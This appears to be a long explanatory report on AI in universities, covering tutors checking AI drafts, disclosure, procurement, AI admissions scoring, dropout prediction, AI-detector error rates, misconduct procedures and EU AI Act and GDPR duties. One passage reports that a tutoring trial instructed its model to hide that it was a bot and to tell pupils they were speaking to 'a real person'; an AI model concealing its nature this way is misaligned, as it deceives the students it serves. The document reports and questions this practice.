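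At 41.2 sessions an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds per session. A typical session in the trial had about eight turns, which leaves roughly 11 seconds per turn to read the pupil's message, check the draft and decide. The approval rate comes from the trial, when tutors may have been less busy. But a university that adopts such a system to save money will want its tutors working near capacity, when checking is hardest.

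A better test would be to put wrong drafts into a simulation like this one, where no real pupil could receive them, and count how many the tutors catch. Someone who had not seen the tutors' decisions could also review a sample of approved messages. The Greek grading experiment suggests that some errors would get through.

Approval rates would be an even weaker measure of essay feedback. Google and Eedi accept that their results are limited evidence for subjects such as history. A comment like "develop your argument further" is seldom wrong enough to reject, so a lecturer could approve ninety of them without helping any students. He would learn more by first writing down the main thing each student should work on, at least for a sample of essays, and then reading the draft comments.

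### Writing the instructions

Teachers can also control a system by writing its instructions. In *PromptHive*, Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2024) built a tool to do this and tested it with ten people, mostly tutors or teaching assistants, who had already written hints by hand for an online tutoring system. The participants wrote prompts telling a model how to produce hints for a college algebra textbook, tried them on sample problems and compared the results. They could also borrow one another's prompts from a shared library.

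For 51 of the 59 lessons the group covered, participants adapted a general prompt to the lesson instead of using it unchanged. Their average rating of the mental workload was 27 out of 100, down from 55 for writing hints by hand. Reza and colleagues also tested the hints on undergraduates recruited online, and report that the hints were comparable to those written by people.

Most participants felt in control, but not completely. One called the model "steerable to an extent" but sometimes "stubborn", and another struggled to make it follow conflicting instructions.

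This design gives teachers control over the approach but not over each hint. A teacher who samples ten hints will probably miss a mistake that occurs in one hint out of a hundred. Her assumptions also spread further through a prompt than through a single lesson or a hint written for one problem. One participant, a middle-school teacher, wrote a general prompt for special education students and asked for emojis, although the textbook was for college students. Her prompt could set the tone for the whole book, so colleagues have good reason to review prompts before students see the results.

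### When teachers cannot tell what students did

A teacher can control every word of her feedback and still have little influence if she doesn't know who wrote the work. Suppose the lecturer tells the history student that her second paragraph draws a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. If a chatbot wrote the paragraph, the comment describes the chatbot's weakness, and the student may paste the comment into the chatbot and submit the new version.

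Kahn, Carrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher agency and generative artificial intelligence*, studied a research-intensive UK university. Their main conclusion was that teachers' agency is bound up with students' agency. Teachers therefore need to talk with students about AI, but uncertainty about how students are using it makes that conversation harder.

According to Glessmer's (2025) summary, *Currently reading Kahn et al. (2025)*, teachers hesitated to ask students about AI because they expected students to say what they thought teachers wanted to hear, and because their power over students made the subject awkward. Teachers also thought AI made students' work worse, while students generally thought it made their work better. If they don't discuss it, both groups are unlikely to find out why the other disagrees.

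Many teachers were also uncomfortable discussing AI with colleagues. This leaves each of them to work out alone what the university's general policy means for a particular seminar. Some worried but took no action, and some refused to engage with AI at all.

Teachers can make it less risky for students to be honest about using AI. They could begin by explaining how they use AI themselves, then ask students about their own use through an ungraded exercise and keep the answers out of misconduct procedures.

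### Telling students what AI did

Universities commonly ask students to declare their use of AI, while teachers may not disclose their own. In 2025, a student at Northeastern University complained about a professor's undisclosed use of AI. A professor there told Anthropic that one reason students might object is that they "are not paying tuition for the LLM's time". That reason alone would also count against textbooks, which teachers rarely write themselves, but a textbook names its author, so students know whose work they are reading.

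*From Prompt to Practice* (2026), a framework from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, proposes four levels of disclosure. It covers course design and teaching materials.

| Level of AI use | Example | Record to keep | What to tell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rewording a paragraph | A short note and the saved chat | Nothing |
| Moderate | First drafts of discussion questions | The AI draft and the revised version | A note beside the material |
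| Significant | The core of a lecture script | An edit log, with reasons and checks | A statement in the course materials |
| Comprehensive | Most of a course's content | Everything from prompts to final version, in a permanent archive | A detailed account of AI's role, its limits and the checks |

The records matter because a statement that "the instructor reviewed" a quiz means little if nobody can see what the instructor changed. Keeping them takes time, and EDUCAUSE warns that few people will do it if it feels like extra work.

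The levels depend mainly on how much AI contributed. This works for lecture notes but not for marks, because a suggested mark of 64 is only two characters long but can determine a student's result. Disclosure about marking and feedback should instead depend on the consequences for the student. Students are unlikely to work out for themselves whether AI was used, since participants in the OpRaise focus groups found it hard to tell human comments from AI comments of the same length.

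Disclosure was incomplete in the Google and Eedi trial. Pupils learned beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but they were not told during a chat whether AI was being used. The companies instructed LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot, and its prompt included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to "a real person". This was partly true because a tutor approved each message, and hiding whether AI was involved made the trial's comparison fairer. Universities don't have that reason to hide AI use in ordinary teaching. They could tell students that AI drafts the messages and a tutor checks them, and give students a way to reach the tutor directly.

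### Who chooses the software and who can drop it

A lecturer who controls his own prompts still has little say if the university has bought the product, built it into the timetable and cannot easily stop using it. Free offers can make this more likely. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) announced a year of free access for American schools and districts that sign up by June 2027. If a university accepted a similar offer, its staff could spend the year building materials and routines around the product, which would make it harder to leave when the university had to start paying.

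Anthropic, an AI provider, says in *Navigating AI in education together* that AI will transform education for the better "only if educators and universities lead the charge". But educators and universities can want different things. The executive who signs the contract may want lower costs, while the lecturer who has to use the product may want smaller classes.

University managers have good reasons to choose software centrally. If hundreds of lecturers each picked their own tool, student data would go to many companies and some students would get better tools than others. A single teacher can easily adopt a tool. For example, instructors anywhere can start using NYU's oral exam software without an approval step. These are reasons to keep a central list of products that meet the university's conditions, but not to require lecturers to use any of them in their teaching.

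A university could divide the decisions along these lines:

- The institution checks security, cost and accessibility, and negotiates a contract that lets staff export their prompts and materials and leave without losing them.
- Departments decide which parts of a course may use the product, after a trial that includes students.
- The academic senate, the body that oversees courses and standards at many universities, approves uses that change how students are taught or assessed.
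- Individual teachers may decline to use it without receiving a heavier workload.

In its guidance, UNESCO asks institutions to consult teachers and learners before deployment, but those consulted may have no power to refuse. Teachers and learners should also have a say when the contract comes up for renewal, because by then they know how the product affects their work. Staff who are uncomfortable discussing AI may contribute little to an open meeting. If a course committee reviewed a few AI drafts each term, along with teachers' changes to them, these staff would have something specific to discuss.

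Unions could negotiate these terms, though they are sometimes involved in adopting the technology themselves. *Relief or displacement?* (2025) describes large public–private partnerships that prepare American schoolteachers to use generative AI, and names the American Federation of Teachers, a union, as an example. Such partnerships can give teachers useful training, but they also give unions an interest in the technology's success, which makes it more important that members can see the terms.

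### Workload, jobs and skills

*The role of teacher agency in realising EdTech's potential*, an article about schools, argues that the design of education platforms and how policy introduces them can add to teachers' workload and limit their professional agency. University teachers could face the same problems if they have to check drafts, keep disclosure records and learn a new system every year.

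If the software does save time, someone has to decide who benefits. In the Google and Eedi simulation, six tutors supervising LearnLM could handle about as many sessions as seven tutors working alone. An employer could keep all seven and give pupils longer sessions, or dismiss one. The estimated cost per session fell from just under £1 to 86 pence, almost entirely because each session needed less of a tutor's time. A university that promises to use AI to give staff more time for students should therefore write the saved hours into its workload rules, because otherwise it could cut them in a later budget.

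Teachers can also keep their jobs but lose the decisions that made their work skilled. Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025) call this concern "deprofessionalisation" in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and also warn of reduced agency and possible cognitive atrophy.

The tutoring trials give some reason for optimism. Three of the five tutors whom Google and Eedi interviewed said they had learned new ways to teach from LearnLM's drafts, and one compared it to watching another teacher. However, most of the trial's tutors had taught for more than ten years and could recognise a good question. Neither tutoring trial has reported whether tutors got better or worse at tutoring without the tool. Google and Eedi's tutors kept running sessions without LearnLM throughout the trial, so a longer trial could compare those sessions month by month.

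The people who tested PromptHive had also learned what makes a good hint by writing hints themselves, one of them for six months. Their successors may start with prompts and never write a hint by hand. A department could give new teachers similar practice by having them write feedback on some essays each term without AI and compare it with a colleague's.

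## Who should decide on admission, student support and misconduct?

People formally decide whom to admit, help and punish, as universities usually say, but software can shape these decisions before anyone makes them. It can rank applicants, so that some get an earlier or closer reading. It can flag some students for an adviser or a misconduct officer but not others. It can also set a default, such as an essay score that stands unless somebody objects. A lecturer who distrusts a suggested mark can read the essay, but an adviser who sees only flagged students cannot tell whom the software missed.

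### Essay scores, interviews and summaries in admissions

Nobody knows how many universities use AI in admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that roughly half of admissions offices used it by 2023, while The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) cites a figure of 17% for American universities. The surveys may have counted different uses of AI, such as copying grades into a database or scoring essays.

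The table shows how five American universities have divided the work. It draws on Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*, the student newspaper's reports about the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), and the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) for Caltech and UCLA.

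| University | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Gives each application essay a score out of 12 | One person also scores each essay; a second steps in if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points |
| Caltech | Interviews applicants on video about research projects they submitted | Faculty and admissions officers review the recordings |
| Syracuse | Reviews transcripts first, drafts a summary and answers readers' questions | Staff review every application and make the decisions |
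| UNC, until it dropped the system | Scored the writing quality of essays from 1 to 4 | Readers saw the score, read the essays and could override it |
| UCLA | Takes no part in review or selection | Two people evaluate each applicant |

Caltech's software chooses the questions but doesn't judge the answers. Ashley Pallie, who runs undergraduate admissions there, wants to know whether applicants can "claim this research intellectually" and whether they show joy in it. An interview is a good way to test whether they can claim the research, for the same reasons an oral exam is. Looking for joy may favour confident speakers over shy applicants and those interviewed in a second language.

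Summaries can influence a reader by what they leave out. In *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, Gecker (2025) reports that Stony Brook University was testing software that searches essays and recommendation letters for facts that give context for poor grades, such as an illness or a parent's death. If the summary omits the illness, a hurried reader may see only the grades.

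The University of Washington's *Guidance on the Use of AI for Graduate Admissions Committees* (2026) is stricter. AI may not rank, select or eliminate applicants, or judge their potential, and the AI-assisted steps must end before a reviewer starts judging. AI may still summarise applications and flag grades below a threshold, so a reviewer can begin with an impression from its summary or flags. The university tells committees to verify every flag and summary and to read the applications themselves.

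### The score that UNC readers could ignore

UNC began using an automatic scoring engine in 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). Unlike a chatbot, the engine compares measurable features of an essay with those of essays people have already scored, and predicts the score a person would give. Rachelle Feldman, who oversees enrolment, said it was more consistent than human graders and freed readers to concentrate on what applicants had to say. She didn't think the score alone would ever decide an application.

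Even if that is true, a score can matter a great deal to applicants near the borderline. In January 2023, UNC had to move 700 North Carolina residents out of its provisional admit pool, another 450 from the waiting list to rejection, and 175 global applicants the other way. Readers had the final say, but in presentations the university told them to pay attention to the computer's essay scores, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when reversing these decisions.

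Applicants had little chance to object. One told The Daily Tar Heel that she learned about the software only after UNC had accepted her (*UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology*, 2025). Others found their scores by asking to see their files.

UNC has since stopped scoring essays this way because applicants' use of AI writing tools had made the scores less useful, according to a spokesperson cited in CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports a consistent pattern in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. After the release of ChatGPT, the essays improved sharply in grammar, style and clarity, the kind of features UNC's engine had scored, but much less in substance.

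### Whether a higher score gets an applicant in

Lee and colleagues tested how far admissions officers follow a score. During its 2022 admissions cycle, a highly selective American university showed a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on the university's past decisions. Officers could use the score to choose what to read first or to spot applications that might otherwise get too little attention. The university did not reject anyone on the score alone.

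The researchers built one version of the model from a single year of past applications and another from two years. The versions were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Where the scores differed, the average gap was about two points. The researchers then chose at random which version's score the officers saw.

Among applicants whose scores differed between the versions, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

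The admissions officers did better than the Greek teachers who were shown a wrong grade. The officers had essays, letters and a school record to weigh, and their score was a rough guide to priorities. The teachers, by contrast, received a finished answer to the question they had to decide. A university could therefore avoid giving decision-makers a draft of the decision.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and an extra 1.1 points would raise a 4.0% chance of admission by more than a quarter. Every officer also saw a score of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether the scores changed who got in by affecting the order in which officers read applications or how carefully they read them.

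Letting people override software doesn't always make decisions fairer. Lee and colleagues describe research on child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose judgement narrowed a racial gap in the software's recommendations from 20% to 9%. They also describe judges in Kentucky who overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

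### What is known about accuracy and bias

Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the essay model for accuracy and fairness, but its public explanation gives no results. Louis Hickman, who leads the university's research team, co-authored a related study, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). He and his colleagues trained language models on human ratings of 3,131 applicants' essays for seven personal qualities, such as leadership. The models reproduced the ratings across demographic groups. A model that reproduces human ratings equally well for every group will also reproduce any prejudice in them.

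*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) gives more cause for concern. In that study, GPT-4o scored argumentative essays from a set of more than 25,000. It made larger errors when scoring non-native English speakers if it had correctly identified them as non-native. The model is now old and these were not admissions essays, so the finding is mainly a reason for universities to test for the same effect.

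Virginia Tech's rule for disagreements would not detect a moderate bias of this kind. The rule is stricter than the previous one, which required a third reader only when two human scores differed by more than four points. But if the AI always scored one group of applicants two points too low and the human readers were right, that gap alone would not send any essay to a second human reader. To find the problem, the university would have to compare the average gap between human and AI scores across groups.

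There is still a good case for the software. Virginia Tech had 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places, with four short essays each, and its human readers averaged two minutes per essay. Juan Espinoza, who manages enrolment there, says the AI doesn't get tired or grumpy, and estimates that it saves at least 8,000 hours and lets applicants hear back a month earlier. Human selection can also be inconsistent. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* reports that one medical school had no consistent score threshold for inviting applicants in 2020. Two tired readers who spend two minutes on each essay are not obviously fairer than one reader and a program. The choice is also partly about money. UCLA pays more than 300 readers to evaluate over 145,000 applicants twice.

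Using software to reduce the number of applications that people read is riskier than using it to give a second score, because an applicant whom the software underrates may never reach a reader who would disagree. A computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin once used a model called GRADE to estimate each applicant's chance of admission from past records. According to *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education*, GRADE reduced the number of full reviews but did not make the final decision.

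### Predicting which students will leave

Early-warning systems estimate which students are likely to drop out, so that staff can offer help. Developers start with the records of former students, including grades, attendance, and logins to the online learning platform, and fit a model that best separates those who left from those who stayed. Many models of this type add up weighted facts and convert the total, *z*, into a probability:

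*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose *z* starts at −2, rises by 1.5 if a student has failed a module and by 0.2 for each week since she last logged in. A student with no failures who logged in this week has an estimated risk of 12%. For a student who has failed a module and last logged in three weeks ago, the estimated risk is 52%. If the university flags everyone above 40%, the second student goes on the adviser's list.

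The 52% means that about half of the students with records like hers left. It doesn't explain why she is absent. She may be ill or working nights, or she may have downloaded all the readings in week 1.

Such a model can treat groups differently even when its flags are equally reliable for both. Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and 30% of the first group and 10% of the second will leave. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the students who will leave, and 60% of the students it flags do leave.

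| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will leave | 300 | 100 |
| Students flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged but would have stayed | 120 | 40 |
| Share of all staying students flagged by mistake | 17% | 4% |

Students in the first group who would have stayed are about four times as likely to be falsely flagged. How much this matters depends on what staff do about a flag. If they make a friendly call, 120 students lose a few minutes each, and the mistakes may even favour their group. If an adviser suggests an easier degree instead, the same mistakes lower expectations for capable students, mostly in the group that already has the higher dropout rate.

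A prediction helps a student only if someone acts on it. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an algorithm-assisted advising programme at Georgia State University, in which Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers had plausibly chosen about two thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm did not have. The advisers' style also affected how students did. The two-thirds figure could mean that the algorithm added little or that the advisers used it sensibly. In either case, good advisers matter more than the software, and a university that buys the software also needs to employ enough of them.

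Software has a clear advantage in timing. A lecturer with 200 students probably won't notice in week 3 that one of them has stopped logging in, and by the time that student fails an exam it may be too late to help. Software can also find students who don't know they could ask for support. Georgia Tech has been testing a tool to identify low-income students who qualify for federal grants without realising it. If that tool flags a student wrongly, someone fills in an unnecessary form.

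A university can therefore let software start an offer of help without a person's approval, but a person should decide anything that could count against the student. This rule works less well when help is scarce. If an adviser has time for 50 calls and the software lists 300 students, those it ranks lower may get no call. The adviser should know roughly how the ranking works and keep some calls for students who ask for help or whom colleagues mention. It would also be better to show her the facts behind a flag, such as two missed deadlines, than only a figure such as 52%, because she can ask about a missed deadline without implying that she expects the student to fail.

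### What an AI detector measures

An AI detector estimates from the style of a text whether AI wrote it. GPTZero, the commercial detector that Isley and colleagues used, estimates how likely a text is to be human-written, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely category with a confidence level. Its "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and AI then rewrote.

The detector's result therefore reflects the wording of the text. A student who worked out her argument in Spanish and had a chatbot translate it might get the same result as one who typed in the essay question and copied the answer. The result doesn't show what either student asked the chatbot to do, who had the ideas or what the course allowed.

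Isley and colleagues checked for false alarms using application essays written before ChatGPT was released. GPTZero flagged almost none of these essays, and the researchers found no sign of extra false alarms for international applicants or people who had taken English tests. A well-known 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software, but they got similar results when they repeated their main analysis with a rival detector, Pangram.

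This is good evidence that high-confidence false alarms were rare for these essays. It is weaker evidence about coursework in 2026, because honest students are used to reading AI prose and may pick up its habits. The researchers also couldn't use the old essays to measure how much AI writing a detector misses, and they had no independent record of who used AI for essays written since ChatGPT.

### How many flagged students are innocent

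Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many innocent students if few students cheat. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of essays students wrote themselves.

| | 10% used AI | 2% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Honest essays | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
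| Innocent students among those flagged | 90 of 890 (10%) | 98 of 258 (38%) |

In general, if *b* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the innocent share of flagged essays is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a flagged student has a 1% chance of being innocent. To work out that chance, the university needs *b*, which it doesn't know and which varies between courses. If half of all students used AI, only about 1% of flagged students would be innocent, but that would still be 50 students, and the percentage wouldn't help any of them prove their innocence.

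False alarms also add up over a degree. An honest student who submits 30 essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's will run a higher risk on every essay. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some would get several, and a panel could easily mistake the second for confirmation of the first.

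A detector could be more useful for checking essays that are already under suspicion for another reason, such as an invented reference, because AI use is more common among those essays. It would help less if the essay's style raised the suspicion, because the marker and the detector may have reacted to the same sentences.

### When readers suspect AI but never say so

Without detectors, universities have to rely on people's hunches, which are worse. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-generated according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. About a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-generated were human-written according to GPTZero.

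The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of AI use, even after the researchers accounted for writing quality and for whether GPTZero classified the essays as AI-written. The suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or the officers may have disliked something that the quality measure didn't capture.

In the actual admissions decisions for 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with about a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of facts about the applicant. For a typical applicant who used AI, the total was about 3.5 points. A penalty isn't unfair in itself, because the programme had banned AI, but the office ran no detector and had no systematic procedure for finding or judging violations. An applicant who naturally wrote in a formal style could be rejected without learning that anyone had suspected her of using AI. After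 seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.

### A fair procedure for the famine essay

Suppose a detector flags the history student's essay. The detector could be right about the two paragraphs that a chatbot drafted, and she would still have done nothing wrong if she declared them, as her department requires. A fair procedure has to be able to reach that result:

1. **Notice.** Before withholding her mark, the university tells her which rule she may have broken, which passages raised the question and that it used a detector. UNC's applicants and the suspected master's applicants couldn't answer doubts that nobody had told them about.
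2. **The evidence.** She receives the detector's full output, with the product's name and what is known about its false alarms, and everything else the panel will see. The university needs evidence from outside the detector. Missing drafts are not enough, because some students work on paper or overwrite their files.
3. **A hearing.** She shows the panel her conversation with the chatbot and explains why she chose her argument. The panel asks about her sources, and allows for nerves and for the weeks that have passed since she wrote the essay.
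4. **A decider free to disagree.** The panel reads the essay and hears her before it sees the score, which reduces anchoring. Nobody judges the panel's work by how many flags it upholds.
5. **Written reasons.** These should still support the finding if someone crosses out every mention of the detector.
6. **An appeal.** Somebody who took no part in the first decision, and has not relied on the same output, looks at the evidence again. Running the essay through the same detector a second time would probably just repeat any mistake.

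If each of the 890 flags in the first column of the table needed two hours of staff time, the university would spend 1,780 hours on them, about 180 of them on innocent students. A university that can't provide proper hearings shouldn't scan every essay. It could use detectors only where it already has other evidence, and put more effort into secure assessment.

Admissions offices can't hold 57,000 hearings, but they can use parts of the procedure. Washington requires graduate programmes to announce their use of AI on the application page, and advises them to log the tools and prompts they use and keep the AI's output in the applicant's file in case of an appeal. An office that scores essays with AI could also let rejected applicants request a reading by someone who hasn't seen the score. Student support requires even less. A student who gets a call from an adviser should be able to find out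 what prompted it, correct any errors in the record, and turn down the help without anyone holding it against her.

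## What do law and regulators require of automated decisions about students?

A university may choose to give students a hearing, reasons and an appeal, but students can insist only on what the law provides. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems and the institutions that use them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions that software can make about people on its own. Neither law bans AI marking. Much depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision, and neither law specifies how much time or effort that requires. The UK has relaxed its version of the GDPR rule. UK complaints bodies also decline to review academic judgement, and it is unclear whether that includes a mark that software proposed.

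### High-risk uses in education

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists four kinds of system in education, defined by what they are intended to do:

- decide on access or admission, or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
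- assess what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
- monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career. In its examples, a system that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final result is high-risk, even if a teacher makes the final decision. So is a learning assistant that gives students feedback during the year, if the teacher later uses its reports to decide their grades. A language app that students choose to use, and that leads to no qualification, is outside the rules.

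Some systems discussed earlier are harder to classify. The Commission excludes software that checks homework for plagiarism, because it does not monitor students during a test. An AI detector that scans take-home essays does a similar job and may be excluded for the same reason, although wrongly flagging an essay can seriously harm the student. A system that predicts who will drop out may not be on the list either, because it doesn't clearly evaluate what students have learned.

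A system on the list can also avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, it must meet one of four conditions, shown here with examples from the Commission.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Averaging marks that a student has already received |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam for ambiguous questions |
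| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Flagging a teacher whose grading has suddenly changed |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating and indexing application documents |

The same model could therefore be high-risk when it suggests a mark to a lecturer and exempt when it only checks her finished marks for inconsistency. This gives universities a legal as well as a psychological reason to have the lecturer mark first.

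The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behaviour. However, the provider (the company or body that develops the system) is the first to judge whether its product is exempt. The provider must document and register that judgement, and authorities can ask to see the documents.

One of the Commission's exemptions looks too generous. It covers software that confirms or rejects a human invigilator's existing suspicion of a student in an online test, on the grounds that the software improves finished human work. But the invigilator has not finished deciding, and a report that the student's typing is "consistent with cheating" could lead the invigilator to accuse a student they had only suspected.

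These examples are guidance, and courts may read the Act differently. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but they were still in draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### What providers and universities must do

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias.

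The university is a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system. Its duties, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include the following:

- Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the university controls them.
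- Tell students when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.
- Suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities.

The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a check or a maximum workload. The lecturer with ninety essays could argue that "necessary support" includes time to read them, and the university could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

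Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, because the bias also depends on the work setting, which the deployer controls. They question whether the law should require awareness alone or regulate the bias itself, and propose that technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI. The Greek grading experiment supports their doubts, because general scepticism about AI did not protect teachers from the bias.

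Universities that build their own tools may have additional legal duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider and must test and document it. A university that builds a marking program on a general chatbot could become a provider this way. It is less clear how the rule applies to a lecturer who pastes essays into a chatbot without telling anyone.

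### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk duties for education were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready.

| Date | What applies to universities |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions; a duty to train staff in AI, which the Omnibus has since weakened |
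| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people, such as an AI tutor |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties for admission, evaluation, placement and test monitoring |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The training duty used to require organisations to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to support staff in learning about it, which is easier to satisfy. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes the transparency rules.

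Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the wording. A private university could therefore keep using an older marking tool without following them, while a public one would probably have to comply by 2030. Nobody has settled whether replacing the language model inside a tool is a significant change, although this can alter the marks it gives.

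The ban on inferring emotions from biometric data is already in force, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Biometric data includes faces, voices, posture and the way someone types. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* allow a system to detect a smile but not to conclude that the person is happy. Exam software therefore may not label a student anxious because of her face or typing.

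The ban does not cover software that infers a mood from the words of an essay, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, and text is not biometric data. A chatbot could therefore infer from a student's messages that she was frustrated. A student may find such inferences intrusive whether they come from text or biometric data. About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

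### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to any software that processes personal data, whether or not it is AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

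Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities name university admission as an example of a significant decision. A degree result probably qualifies too. It is less clear whether a single essay mark does, unless it decides whether a student passes or keeps her place.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a university might avoid it by having a person confirm each result. Under the same guidelines, a token check is not enough, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

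The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it decided nothing, the bank could say a person had decided, and the woman would lose her protection.

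By the same reasoning, an AI mark of 64 could itself be a decision if the lecturer nearly always adopts the tool's suggestion. A university could check this by counting how often its staff change the tool's marks. The score in Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment would probably carry less legal risk, because it had little detectable effect on who got in.

SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a university may run the tool itself. The ruling also concerned access to contracts, and no court appears to have applied it to a mark. If one did, the university would need an exception. It could hardly argue that AI marking is necessary for its contract with students when it has long marked without it, and students may not feel free to refuse consent. The remaining exception is national legislation, which would have to authorise the practice and include safeguards.

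### Where a right to an explanation comes from

The text of Article 22 does not mention a right to an explanation, although people often credit it with one. The phrase appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introduction, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights by itself.

Article 15 is a firmer basis. It lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the right to this information in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that providing a complex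 formula would not be enough. A student whose mark fell under Article 22 could ask for the same kind of explanation.

Students have some access to reasons even when a person makes the decision. In 2017, the court held in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. But this entitles students only to comments that exist, so if a lecturer confirms a mark without comment, there are no comments from the lecturer to disclose.

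The European Commission's *Article 86* contains a newer right that covers the famine essay better, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using AI output. Someone who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is significant, the system is high-risk, and no other EU law already provides the same right.

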